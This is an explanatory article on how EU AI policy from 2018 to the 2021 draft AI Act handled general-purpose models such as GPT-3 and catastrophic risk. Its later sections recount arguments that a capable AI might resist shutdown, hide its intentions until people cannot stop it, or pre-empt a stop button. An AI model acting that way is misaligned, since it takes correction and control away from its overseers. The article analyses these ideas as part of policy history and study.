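# Why EU AI policy before 2022 left out general-purpose models and catastrophic risk

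## What was EU AI policy between 2018 and 2021, and what was missing from it?

Between April 2018 and April 2021, the European Union went from a general strategy on artificial intelligence (AI) to a draft of the AI Act, an early attempt at a single law for the whole technology. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted European companies and public bodies to use far more AI, and it wanted to protect people's safety and rights when they did. Under the draft, AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, would have to meet strict requirements before anyone could sell it. The draft had no category for models that can serve many purposes, and it contained almost nothing on society-wide disasters. Negotiators later added rules on both, which are in the final Act of 2024.

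### How the EU makes a law

With few exceptions, only the Commission may write the first draft of an EU law. The draft then goes to the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and to the Council of the European Union, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. Each can amend the text, and it becomes law only when both accept the same version. The two had equal standing on the AI Act, according to the briefing *Artificial intelligence act*. They can therefore fill a gap in the Commission's draft, but someone in the Parliament or the Council has to notice the gap, write a rule and win a majority for it.

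The Parliament can also ask the Commission for a law. It did so for AI in October 2020, attaching its own text for a regulation on ethical principles. In the same month the European Council, a separate body made up mainly of national heads of government, asked for a clear determination of which AI applications should count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the draft AI Act, mentions both requests.

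### From strategy to draft law

The Commission often publishes non-binding papers before it proposes a law. A communication sets out the Commission's policy, and a white paper presents options for legislation for public comment.

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, a communication of 25 April 2018, is mostly about helping Europe catch up in AI. Private investment in AI in 2016 was roughly €2.4 to 3.2 billion in Europe and €12.1 to 18.6 billion in North America. The Commission wanted public and private investment together to reach at least €20 billion by the end of 2020. Ethics and law came third, after investment and jobs. The risks the Commission named there were injuries caused by AI and liability for them, criminals abusing or attacking AI systems, and bias and discrimination.

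In the strategy, the Commission also promised ethics guidelines. It assigned them to a High-Level Expert Group, whose 52 members it chose after an open call, according to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The group published a draft in December 2018. The draft received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and the group published the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for it, including human oversight, technical safety, privacy and non-discrimination.

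The European Commission endorsed the seven requirements on the same day, in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It held that how strictly an application is supervised should depend on its impact. An application that suggests an unsuitable book does much less damage than one that misdiagnoses a cancer, so it may need less supervision. The guidelines were voluntary, but this example already contains much of the later law's reasoning, because it judges an application by what happens to the person affected.

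By February 2020 the European Commission was planning legislation. Its new president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised a European approach to the "human and ethical implications" of AI, and the Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) outlined a possible law. The paper divided harm into material harm, such as injury, death and damage to property, and immaterial harm, such as loss of privacy or discrimination in access to a job. An application would normally count as high-risk only if it belonged to a sector where significant risks are to be expected, such as healthcare or transport, and the particular use was also risky. Hospital appointment software would meet the first condition but not the second. Recruitment and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces) would count as high-risk in any sector.

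The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Risk now meant significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and the Commission classified systems chiefly by their intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies. Fundamental rights are the rights in the EU Charter. Those that come up most often in connection with AI are dignity, privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial.

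The draft was also a market law, based mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules so that goods and services can move freely. Its first recital, one of the numbered reasons that open an EU law, mentions the internal market first, then the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, 2021).

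### The general-purpose model

In these papers, the Commission had in mind AI systems whose purpose is easy to state. The 2018 strategy described systems that learn from data and then help with decisions "in the same domain". Its example was a program that learns from a computer network's data and then spots attacks on that network. The White Paper's examples were similar: a driverless car, a facial analysis program, and a tool that predicts whether offenders will reoffend.

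There is no such answer for a general-purpose AI model, because it can do many different tasks and companies can build it into many products. Developers make one by pre-training, which means running a very large neural network over an enormous body of text and giving it a simple task, usually predicting the next word. After each round of guesses, a procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right answers slightly more likely. Over hundreds of billions of words, the network learns grammar, facts, styles of writing and some ability to work through problems, although nobody has taught it any of these separately.

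The developer or someone else can then adapt the model. A company that wants to answer customers' complaints can train it further on a smaller collection of complaints and good replies, which changes the model's parameters. Or it can describe the task in ordinary language and supply a few examples with each request, without changing the parameters.

GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI presented in May 2020, made this last method famous. The model had 175 billion parameters and could translate, answer questions, do simple arithmetic and write passable news articles from a written instruction and a few examples, without further training. Within weeks, OpenAI began to offer other companies access to it over the internet, and they started to build products with it.

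This is awkward for a law that regulates each system according to its purpose. OpenAI could not name a single purpose, because its customers chose the uses. A fault from pre-training, such as a prejudice in the original text, could also pass into every product that relied on the model, while the firms selling those products had no access to the training data and could not redo the training. If the law places duties only on the last firm in the chain, some of those duties will fall on the firm least able to carry them out.

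The White Paper contained a principle that could have dealt with this. It said that each obligation should fall on whoever is best placed to address the risk, and for risks from the development phase that may be the developer. For GPT-3, the developer would be OpenAI. But the Commission was thinking of the developer and the user of a single application, and it limited the new requirements to high-risk applications. The White Paper did not discuss firms that supplied a model for other people's applications.

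Timing explains part of this. The White Paper came out three months before GPT-3, so the novelty of the technology is a reasonable explanation in that case. It is a weaker explanation for the draft AI Act, which came out eleven months after GPT-3. The method was also older than GPT-3, since Google had published BERT, a pre-trained language model that others could adapt to their own tasks, in 2018.

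### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm to a whole society or to humanity, such as mass casualties or the collapse of the systems that supply power, water or money. AI could contribute to such harm by helping someone make a biological weapon, or by failing in thousands of places at once if they all depend on the same model.

Another route is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The usual worry is that a very capable system will pursue a goal its makers did not intend, and will work around attempts to stop it because being stopped would keep it from that goal. The Commission's White Paper gave a stop button in a driverless car as an example of human oversight. That is a sensible safeguard against an ordinary malfunction, but it is of little use against a system that can foresee the button being pressed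 and act first.

EU law on products and rights deals mostly with harm to identifiable people. If a recruitment program marks down women, a rejected applicant can complain, a court can compare her treatment with that of male applicants, and she can be compensated and the program corrected. Regulators also learn from such cases how often this happens. With a catastrophe, there may be no earlier cases. No particular person can complain beforehand, and compensation afterwards may be impossible or pointless. The cause may even be a use that no provider intended. A rule against such harm therefore has to work almost entirely by prevention, based on evidence that people will dispute.

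The two kinds of harm overlap. The Charter protects the right to life, and a disaster that kills thousands of people is a matter of health and safety, so the wording of the 2021 draft did not exclude catastrophe. But the draft did not require anyone to look for harm of that size, or for the particular ways advanced AI might cause it.

### What the documents did contain

The 2018 strategy does not mention catastrophe, loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can do intellectually. The Commission did write that "the stakes could not be higher", but in a passage about a strategic technology and fierce global competition. The strategy touches on the missing subjects only indirectly, in two places. In a paragraph on liability, the Commission warned that advanced robots and connected products may act in ways that nobody envisaged when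 they first went into operation, and concluded that safety and liability rules might need review. A footnote lists the Asilomar AI principles, which researchers drew up at a conference in California in 2017, among the efforts that could inspire the ethics guidelines. One of those principles calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks.

The strategy also included a plan to benchmark the capabilities of AI systems and so give a realistic picture of the technology. Much of the later regulation of general-purpose models starts with measuring capabilities. In 2018, the benchmarks were meant to inform debate and policy, and developers had no duties that depended on the results.

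The expert group's mandate included advice on "mid to long-term challenges and opportunities", and its members argued over long-term risk while they wrote the guidelines. None of that argument appeared in the Commission's communication of April 2019, which does not mention long-term or catastrophic risk. The Commission wrote that AI's impact should be considered for "society as a whole", but went on to discuss elections, political opinion and people's social skills. It mentioned future generations once, as beneficiaries of biodiversity and a habitable environment. The passages on safety come closer to addressing catastrophic risk. They say that AI systems should have a fall-back plan, that their unintended consequences should be reversible where possible, and that a system humans can oversee less should undergo more testing and stricter governance. The Commission did not extend that last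 idea to systems that might escape oversight altogether, which by the same reasoning would need the strictest governance.

In the White Paper, the Commission said that AI's characteristics, including unpredictability and partly autonomous behaviour, can make existing law harder to enforce. It also recognised that systems which learn in use can develop risks that were absent when they went on sale. But it wrote that developers largely define and constrain the behaviour of AI products, and that humans set the goals. Anyone who accepts that view has little reason to write a rule about loss of control. The Commission also left military AI and further measures against criminal misuse outside the paper's scope, although much of the large-scale harm people fear from AI would come from military or criminal use. A footnote does list malicious use and critical infrastructure among the safety issues.

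National governments used similar language. In October 2020 the Council's presidency called for action on the opacity, bias, unpredictability and partly autonomous behaviour of certain AI systems, to make them compatible with fundamental rights. The Commission cited this in the draft Act, which also mentioned negative consequences for "individuals or the society". The Commission meant to limit the law to concrete situations that already gave cause for concern, or could reasonably be expected to do so in the near future. The draft required human oversight of high-risk systems, which is a safeguard against losing control of a listed application. The explanatory memorandum describes models as something Europe should develop with the help of better access to data.

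People in and around the EU institutions knew that AI could behave unpredictably, that several firms might share responsibility for one system, and that harm could extend beyond individuals. But the April 2021 draft set no obligations for the developer of a model like GPT-3 based on what the model could do, and it did not require anyone to assess whether an AI system might cause a catastrophe or escape human control.

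## How did the 2021 proposal decide which AI was risky, and where did a general-purpose model fall?

The draft AI Act classified AI systems by the use their providers intended. The provider of a system for screening job applicants would have had many duties, while the provider of a system with no particular purpose would have had hardly any, however capable the system was. OpenAI could therefore have offered GPT-3 in Europe much as before. If another firm had built the model into a product for one of the purposes on the Commission's list, that firm would have had the heavy duties.

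### The White Paper's test

This way of sorting AI goes back to the European Commission's White Paper, which tested for both a risky sector and a risky use. According to Inside Privacy's legal commentary *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence (Part 2 of 4)*, the future law would list the risky sectors "specifically and exhaustively", and healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector were likely entries. The Commission would update the list from time to time.

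According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, whether a use was risky would depend on if it had legal or similarly significant consequences for a person or company, if it could cause injury, death or significant damage, and if the people affected could avoid its effects.

This test depends on where an AI system will be used and what it will do there. GPT-3's customers decided both, so the model itself would not have counted as high-risk.

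By April 2021 the Commission had dropped the two-part formula but kept most of its content. Recruitment and remote biometric identification, which had been exceptions to the sector rule, became regular entries in a list of high-risk uses. The list also included energy and road traffic, under critical infrastructure. The proposal covered healthcare mostly through existing EU law on medical devices, and it split the public sector into separate areas for benefits, policing, migration and the courts.

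### What counted as an AI system

Article 3 of the draft defined an AI system as software that was developed with a technique listed in Annex I and that pursues objectives set by people, for instance by producing text, making a forecast or recommending a decision. Annex I listed machine learning, including deep learning, and older methods based on logic, statistics and search. Digital Policy Alert's *Title I* reproduces both the article and the annex.

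GPT-3, offered as an online service, would almost certainly have counted as an AI system under the draft, because it was built with deep learning and generates content for an objective set by the customer's instruction. OpenAI would have been its provider despite being American, since the draft applied to any provider that placed a system on the EU market.

Meeting the definition of AI had few consequences, because most of the duties applied only to systems classified as high-risk. The Commission could add new techniques to Annex I by its own decision, unless the Parliament or the Council objected, so a new way of building AI was unlikely to stay outside the law for long. But the Commission gave itself much less room to change which systems counted as high-risk.

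The draft did not define "model", though it used the word in the articles on high-risk systems, such as in passages on training data and on inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. It defined "placing on the market" as the first supply of an AI system in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 3* shows that the same definition in the final Act covers "an AI system or a general-purpose AI model".

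The missing words mattered most for developers who publish a file of trained parameters for others to download, because it was unclear whether such a file was already an AI system. Portugal's government raised a related problem in November 2021, in comments headed *Artificial intelligence act*. It pointed out that researchers regularly upload models to public repositories, and that the draft's wording might turn the researchers or the repositories' operators into regulated entities. Portugal was worried about overregulation and wanted the Council to exclude internal research and development from the terms "placing on the market" and "putting into service".

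### Intended purpose

Under Article 3, a system's intended purpose included the specific context and conditions of use, as the provider described them in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. A risky use that appeared in advertising would therefore count even if the manual left it out. But if the provider described no particular use, an authority had nothing to compare with the list of high-risk uses.

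According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft, classifying AI by its intended purpose was in line with existing product safety law. The presidency of the Council of the European Union later took the view that general-purpose systems have no intended purpose and so do not trigger the requirements. It set out this view in a compromise text of November 2021, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*.

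The Commission recognised that people use products in ways the maker did not intend. Its draft defined "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. An employer using an all-purpose text generator to rank job applicants would be an example. However, foreseeable misuse played no part in deciding whether a system was high-risk. Article 9 required only the providers of systems already classified as high-risk to assess it. If it had counted in classification, OpenAI would have found it hard to argue that GPT-3 was not high-risk.

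Because a system's intended purpose depends on how the provider describes it, providers also have a reason to word their descriptions carefully. The final Act kept the concept, and Bertuzzi reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (2025) that some providers of general-purpose systems have tried to reduce their obligations by ruling out high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies.

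### The four levels of risk

The European Commission presented the draft as a response to the risks of "specific uses of AI", which it divided into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk.

Article 5 banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability, to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. It also banned social scoring by public authorities, and barred the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places except for certain purposes, such as finding a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack. Each ban concerned something people do to others with an AI system, so a developer could not breach Article 5 merely by building a system with dangerous abilities.

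Under Article 6, a system was high-risk if it was a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product already needed an outside body's assessment before sale. The relevant EU laws cover products such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. For cars, aircraft, ships and trains, the requirements would not apply directly, but the Commission would have to take them into account when it made later rules under the laws for those sectors.

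A system could also be high-risk because its use appeared in Annex III, which listed 21 uses in eight areas.

| Area in Annex III | Number of uses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric identification and categorisation | 1 | Identifying people at a distance |
| Critical infrastructure | 1 | Safety components in road traffic and in water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
| Education and vocational training | 2 | Deciding on admission, assessing students |
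| Employment | 2 | Screening job applications, deciding on promotion |
| Essential private and public services | 3 | Scoring credit, deciding on benefits |
| Law enforcement | 7 | Predicting whether someone will reoffend |
| Migration, asylum and border control | 4 | Helping to examine asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | 1 | Helping judges to research and apply the law |

Eleven of the 21 uses on the list concern policing and migration, where the state has great power over individuals. All 21 entries contain the word "intended". The list reflects the Commission's focus on present and near-term risks.

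The provider of a high-risk system had to manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation, and supply instructions. The system had to log its own operation and be accurate, secure and open to human oversight. Before selling the system, the provider had to check that it met these requirements. In seven of the eight areas, the provider generally did this without an outside inspector. The provider then had to register the system in a public EU database, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents.

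Article 52 required transparency for limited-risk systems. Providers of chatbots had to ensure people knew they were dealing with AI, unless this was obvious. Professional users had to disclose deepfakes (images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic), with exceptions for policing and free expression. They also had to inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. The deepfake rule did not cover text, which was all that GPT-3 produced.

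Providers of the remaining systems had no new duties before sale. Under Article 69, the Commission and national governments would encourage them to follow voluntary codes of conduct. The Commission had considered mandatory requirements for all AI systems, whatever their risk, which would have covered GPT-3. It chose rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes for the rest because it wanted to keep compliance costs low and avoid slowing the uptake of AI. The memorandum listed no option for classifying systems by their capabilities.

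### How the list could grow

The Commission expected new uses of AI to appear. Article 7 let it add them to Annex III through a delegated act, a decision that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. The Commission could add a system only if its provider intended it for one of the eight existing areas and it posed a risk to health and safety or to fundamental rights at least as great, in severity and probability, as the risk from systems already on the list.

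The Commission could thus have added software that watches students for signs of cheating, since education was already one of the eight areas. It could not have added software that designs proteins or gives advice on chemical synthesis, because scientific research was not one of them. It also could not have added general-purpose models as a class, since their developers did not intend them for any particular area. Researchers at the University of Cambridge criticised this restriction in 2021.

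To add a ninth area, the Commission would have had to propose an amendment to the law itself and get it through the Parliament and the Council. Article 84 required the Commission to consider every year whether Annex III needed changes. The law would begin to apply two years after it entered into force, and the Commission's first report on the law as a whole was not due until three years after that.

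The condition about the type of harm was less restrictive, since mass deaths would meet it, but other large-scale harms fit it poorly. If many banks' AI systems reacted to the same signal and set off a financial collapse, a whole society would suffer, but it might be hard to show a risk to anyone's health or identify whose fundamental rights were at stake. A gradual loss of human control over important decisions raises the same difficulty.

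Article 7 also contained criteria for comparing a new risk with the existing ones. The Commission had to consider several questions, including whether people could opt out of an outcome, whether they were in a vulnerable position, whether the outcome was easily reversible and whether existing law already offered a remedy. These questions suit harm to an individual, such as a person who has been refused a loan. One criterion addressed scale, asking the Commission to consider the intensity of the harm and its "ability to affect a plurality of persons". Another was whether a system's use had already caused harm or raised significant concern about it, "as demonstrated by reports or documented allegations" to national authorities. An unprecedented catastrophe could meet this criterion only through reports of concern.

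The Commission had to consider these criteria, but a new use did not have to meet all of them. The Commission could therefore have argued for adding a use with a small chance of enormous harm, but only if that use fell within one of the eight areas.

### GPT-3 and a recruitment tool

If the draft had been in force when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to customers, and OpenAI had offered it through an interface with no stated purpose beyond letting customers' programs send text and receive text in reply, OpenAI would have been the provider of an AI system. None of the bans would have covered GPT-3, and it would have been neither a safety component of a regulated product nor intended by OpenAI for any use in Annex III. OpenAI would therefore not have had to document the training data, test the model for bias or enter it in the EU database.

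OpenAI might have to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, but only if it intended GPT-3 to interact with people. Because the public uses GPT-3 through customers' programs, the duty falls more naturally on a customer that builds a chatbot.

Suppose a small software firm trains GPT-3 further on old job applications and recruiters' decisions on them, then sells the result under its own name as a tool that ranks applicants. The tool is high-risk because Annex III includes the screening of job applications. The firm is the tool's provider, and the European Commission wrote in recital 53 that the provider should take responsibility whether or not it designed or developed the system. The firm must therefore meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, including those that concern OpenAI's work.

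The small firm would have had the most trouble with Article 10, which required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The draft defined training data as the data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, which on a literal reading includes the text on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. No collection of hundreds of billions of words is free of errors, and the firm could not have inspected it anyway. A lenient authority might have checked only the firm's own file of job applications, but then nobody would have examined the data that gave the model most of its abilities. If the firm had adapted GPT-3 with written instructions alone, it would have had no training data of its own to check.

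The firm's technical documentation also had to describe any "pre-trained systems or tools provided by third parties" and how the firm had used or modified them. The firm could easily name GPT-3 and describe its own changes, but it could give details of the original training only if OpenAI had published or agreed to supply them.

The highest fines were for the banned practices and for breaches of Article 10, the rule this firm was least able to follow. The maximum was €30 million or, for a company, 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. For most other breaches, it was €20 million or 4 per cent. Authorities had to consider the size of the company, so a small firm would probably have paid far less.

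An employer that buys the tool is a "user" under the draft. It has to follow the firm's instructions, keep any logs it controls and monitor how the tool works. If the employer has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must stop using the tool and inform the firm.

Article 28 applied only to high-risk systems. A distributor, user or other third party became the provider of such a system if it sold the system under its own name, changed the system's intended purpose once it was on the market, or substantially modified it. In the last two cases, the original provider was no longer the provider. For instance, a customer that turned a system for grading exams into one for screening job applicants would take on the provider's duties, and the original seller would lose them.

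The rule on changes of purpose does not apply to the small firm because GPT-3 was not high-risk as OpenAI offered it. The firm still becomes a provider because it sells a high-risk system under its own name. OpenAI has no high-risk duties before or after that sale.

The case is harder if a recruiter pastes applications into GPT-3 and asks for a ranking. An authority could argue that the recruiter's employer has put a high-risk system into service for its own use and so become a provider. The employer could reply that it has developed nothing and is only using a system that was never high-risk, because OpenAI did not intend it for this use. Article 28 covered changes of purpose only for systems that were already high-risk. If the employer's argument succeeded, nobody would have a provider's duties, although the applicants would face much the same risk as before.

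The small firm would have needed OpenAI's help to comply, but the Commission addressed such help only in recital 60. It wrote there that third parties supplying software, software tools and components, "pre-trained models and data", or network services "should cooperate, as appropriate" with providers and users to help them meet their obligations. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves, and no article in the draft required these suppliers to cooperate. The firm would have had to secure OpenAI's help by contract, with little bargaining power.

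Recital 60 and the rules on technical documentation show that the Commission knew about pre-trained models in April 2021. It saw them as components that a manufacturer buys and builds into its own product. The manufacturer is normally well placed to take responsibility for a component, because it knows what the product is for and can test the component or find another supplier. GPT-3 was an unusual component because it provided most of the finished tool's capabilities, and the firm that bought it knew much less about it than OpenAI did.

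### Human oversight and serious incidents

The draft did address control in Article 14, which required that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it was in use. As appropriate to the circumstances, they had to be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it behaved unexpectedly, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The article also covered automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

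Recital 48 came closer to addressing loss of control. The Commission wrote that, where appropriate, a high-risk system should have built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and should respond to its human operator. Many AI safety researchers would want the same of any powerful system, but the draft applied this only to high-risk systems, to reduce risks from intended use or foreseeable misuse. The employer's staff would be able to stop the recruitment tool, but OpenAI would have no duty to ensure it could control the underlying model.

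A developer might also lose control of a model before selling it, such as during training or internal research. The draft's main duties applied only when someone placed a system on the market or put it into service, and the draft did not count AI research as a high-risk use. It would not have required a company running a powerful experimental model on its own computers to show that it could shut the model down.

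The draft acknowledged mass harm most clearly in recital 34, which classified AI systems in critical infrastructure as high-risk because their failure could endanger life and health "at large scale" and disrupt social and economic life. But this concerned systems that fail at the task they were installed to do, such as controlling an electricity grid. A general-purpose model might cause a blackout without failing, by helping an attacker write malicious code.

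The definition of a serious incident was also broad. It covered events that led, or might have led, to a death, to serious damage to health, property or the environment, or to "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. It had no upper limit, so a catastrophe would have qualified. The definition mattered mainly because Article 62 required providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them. OpenAI would have had no such duty for GPT-3 itself. Article 62 could also be read as covering only incidents that breached EU rules on fundamental rights, and the wording of the memorandum supports that reading. Under either reading, the report would come after the event, so it could help prevent a second accident but would be of little use if the first was a catastrophe.

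Testing might have revealed a dangerous capability earlier. The draft required tests for high-risk systems, but under Article 9 these did not have to "go beyond what is necessary to achieve" the system's intended purpose. The small firm would have had to test whether its tool ranked applicants accurately and consistently, but not whether the underlying model could also help someone make a poison.

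The proposal gave national authorities one power that extended beyond high-risk systems. Under Article 65, they could investigate any AI system if they had sufficient reason to think it presented a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system complied with the law but was still dangerous, Article 67 let them order the company to remove the risk or withdraw the system. In principle, an authority could have used this power against GPT-3. But the proposal did not require OpenAI to look for or report dangerous capabilities, so the authority would have had to learn of the danger from someone else, such as outside researchers or the press.

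## Was catastrophic risk raised with EU policymakers, and what became of it?

Between 2016 and 2019, a member of the European Parliament, speakers at a parliamentary workshop and some of the Commission's own expert advisers warned that people might lose control of advanced AI. Colleagues usually cut the warnings down before they went further, and the Commission used almost none of them when it began to plan legislation.

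### The Parliament's robotics resolution

In 2015 the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs began work on a request for a law about robots, chiefly to settle who pays when a robot causes damage. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, wrote the draft, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016). In it she warned that AI could overtake human intellect "within the space of a few decades", and that if people did not prepare for this, they might be unable to control their own creation, and perhaps unable "to ensure the survival of the species".

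The committee removed most of this passage within eight months. *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), the version it sent to the full Parliament, changed the few decades to "the long-term" and ended the sentence at the possibility that AI "could surpass human intellectual capacity". It cut the words about control and survival, so the sentence no longer explained why this could be dangerous. Parliament adopted the shortened sentence unchanged on 16 February 2017, as recital P of *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (European Parliament, 2017).

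Although the committee weakened the explanation of the danger, it strengthened the response with two additions. In paragraph 3, the Parliament called it essential to guarantee "that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". In paragraph 7, it asked the Commission and national governments to stimulate research into the possible long-term risks and opportunities of AI, and to start a public dialogue on the consequences as soon as possible. Delvaux's first draft had asked only for research programmes with short-term checks on their results. Members may have found it easier to agree on research and human control than on a threat to human survival.

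Long-term risk was still a side issue in the resolution. The Parliament wanted to begin with liability, and most of its requests concerned robots. It asked the Commission to define a "smart robot" as something with at least a minor physical support, a definition that would hardly cover a language model on a remote server. In its April 2018 strategy, the Commission took up liability for advanced robots but not the request for research into long-term risks.

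### A debate on whether to fear AI

The European Parliament's panel for Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA), which informs members about new technologies, held a debate in Brussels on 19 October 2017 about whether it was rational to be optimistic about AI. María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish member, had requested the debate. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the opening talk, followed by four researchers from different fields, who each then wrote a chapter for the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018). The Parliament also published the chapters in Spanish as *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018).

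Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, thought the danger was imaginary and gave three reasons, which he called laws of AI. The first was that intelligence grows only when it has to overcome new challenges, so a program that reads number plates will go on reading number plates, even if it can modify itself. The second was that intelligence needs the right structure for each problem. Bentley relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no algorithm outperforms all others on every problem, and concluded that engineers would have to invent a new method for each new task. The third was that intelligence needs exhaustive testing, which would slow progress more and more as the number of cases to test grew. A system that sorts objects by ten colours has ten kinds of object to get right, while one that uses a hundred features with ten values each has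 10^100.

Bentley also pointed to the field's poor record of prediction. In 1961 Claude Shannon, a founder of computer science, expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. Bentley expected newer forecasts of human-level AI to be no more accurate, and feared that exaggerated claims would lead to regulation that stifled innovation. He wanted policymakers to write safety tests and certificates for each safety-critical application, such as driverless cars. The Commission's 2021 draft looks similar, but product safety law already worked that way, so Bentley's chapter may not have influenced it.

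His technical argument now looks weak. The theorem compares algorithms across all possible problems, including those without any pattern. Translation, arithmetic and news writing share many patterns, and two years later OpenAI trained GPT-3 to do all three with a single method. Predicting the next word of almost any text also provided the varied challenges that Bentley thought a growing intelligence would need. His point about testing is stronger, but he assumed that developers would test a system thoroughly before releasing it widely, which the 2021 draft would not have required of developers of general-purpose models.

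Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden, defended the opposite view. He discussed unemployment and autonomous weapons, then superintelligence, meaning a machine that clearly surpasses people across the whole range of intellectual skills. He considered separately whether anyone will build such a machine and what it would do.

On the first question, Häggström argued that the human brain, as a product of evolution, is unlikely to be the most intelligent possible arrangement of matter. If better arrangements exist and a computer can simulate them, superintelligence is possible in principle. The brain is also a counterexample to Bentley, since it solves many problems that nobody designed it for. On timing, Häggström cited a survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers. Their median estimate for human-level AI was 2050, and they gave superintelligence a 50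 per cent chance of following within 30 years. Because the answers varied widely, he thought it reasonable to allow that it could take decades or centuries, or never happen. He warned against assuming that an event must be far off because its date is uncertain.

On the second question, Häggström relied on two claims by the researchers Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. One is that a system of almost any level of intelligence can have almost any goal, so intelligence alone would not lead a machine to want what people want. The other is that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate aims. A machine built to make as many paper clips as possible will make more if it keeps running, acquires resources and prevents anyone from changing its goal. It therefore has a reason to resist being switched off, and even to hide its intentions until people can no longer stop it. Häggström concluded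 that developers have to give a system suitable goals before it becomes superintelligent, since it may not let them correct the goals afterwards.

At the workshop, Pinker answered that engineers should simply not build a machine with the goal of surviving. Häggström replied that nobody would need to give it that goal, because it follows from nearly any other goal. His argument depends on the theory of Omohundro and Bostrom, which he wrote is open to revision and lacks the certainty of a mathematical theorem. The theory describes a system that plans to achieve a fixed goal, and in 2018 it was unclear whether future AI would work like that.

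Häggström took part in the debate he describes, so his accounts of it call for some caution. He introduced the chapter on his blog soon after the event, in *Three papers on AI futurology* (Häggström, 2017), and later explained that he had remarked on the word "optimism" because it was prominent in the event's marketing (Häggström, 2024). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) summary of the workshop supports his account of Bentley's position, at least. It gives Bentley's view as being that AI "does not, and will never" have the general intelligence to threaten humanity seriously.

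Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at the University of Oxford, concentrated on the benefits of AI. AI combines competence, which only people and animals used to have, with the ease of copying software, and developers can direct it at almost any goal. Brundage thought this created both great opportunity and great risk. To enjoy the benefits, people would first have to solve the "control problem", which means making sure that AI systems pursue the goals people want without causing harm while they learn, misunderstanding their instructions or resisting human control. Governments would also have to prevent AI from concentrating power in a few hands, and developers would have to avoid neglecting safety in a race with each other.

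For the rest of the chapter, Brundage assumed that people had met these conditions. AI could then speed up science, help to monitor arms control agreements and free people from unwanted work. Because the systems of 2018 were so limited, he thought they were unlikely to evade being switched off. He did not predict whether things would go well. The chapter's optimism depended on solving the problem that Häggström described, though a member of the Parliament could easily have read it as reassurance.

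Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was more concerned with what governments should do. According to a report on the workshop by CSaP, a science policy centre at Cambridge, he asked the audience to separate risks by their time horizon. He considered superhuman intelligence by 2070 much less certain than a surge in unemployment around 2030, and thought governments should deal with both, but in different ways. He also called for a European ban on research into artificial consciousness. In *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, a later, expanded version of his chapter, he proposed binding worldwide safety standards for AI research, because without them research could move to wherever standards were lowest. He wanted the EU to begin with rules of its own.

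Three of the four authors thus treated loss of control as a subject for policy, although they disagreed about how much to emphasise it. Giménez Barbat leaned towards Bentley in her foreword, writing that legislators must resist the temptation to legislate on problems that do not exist. Her example of an exaggerated fear was the idea that a superintelligence would inevitably turn against humanity, though none of the four had claimed that this was inevitable. The chapters were background material, and the Parliament did not accompany them with a request to the Commission.

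### The expert group's draft

Metzinger raised catastrophic risk with the Commission when he joined its High-Level Expert Group in 2018. In *No red lines*, a 2019 German article that AlgorithmWatch republished in English, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives among the group's 52 members, or 26 including industry associations. Only four members were experts in ethics, and ten organisations worked on consumer protection and civil rights.

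The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for comment on 18 December 2018. The draft listed five critical concerns: identifying people without their consent, AI that poses as a human, the scoring of citizens, lethal autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns". The group's members wrote that they had not agreed on how serious these concerns were, and they called the passage on longer-term concerns, section 5.5, "highly controversial".

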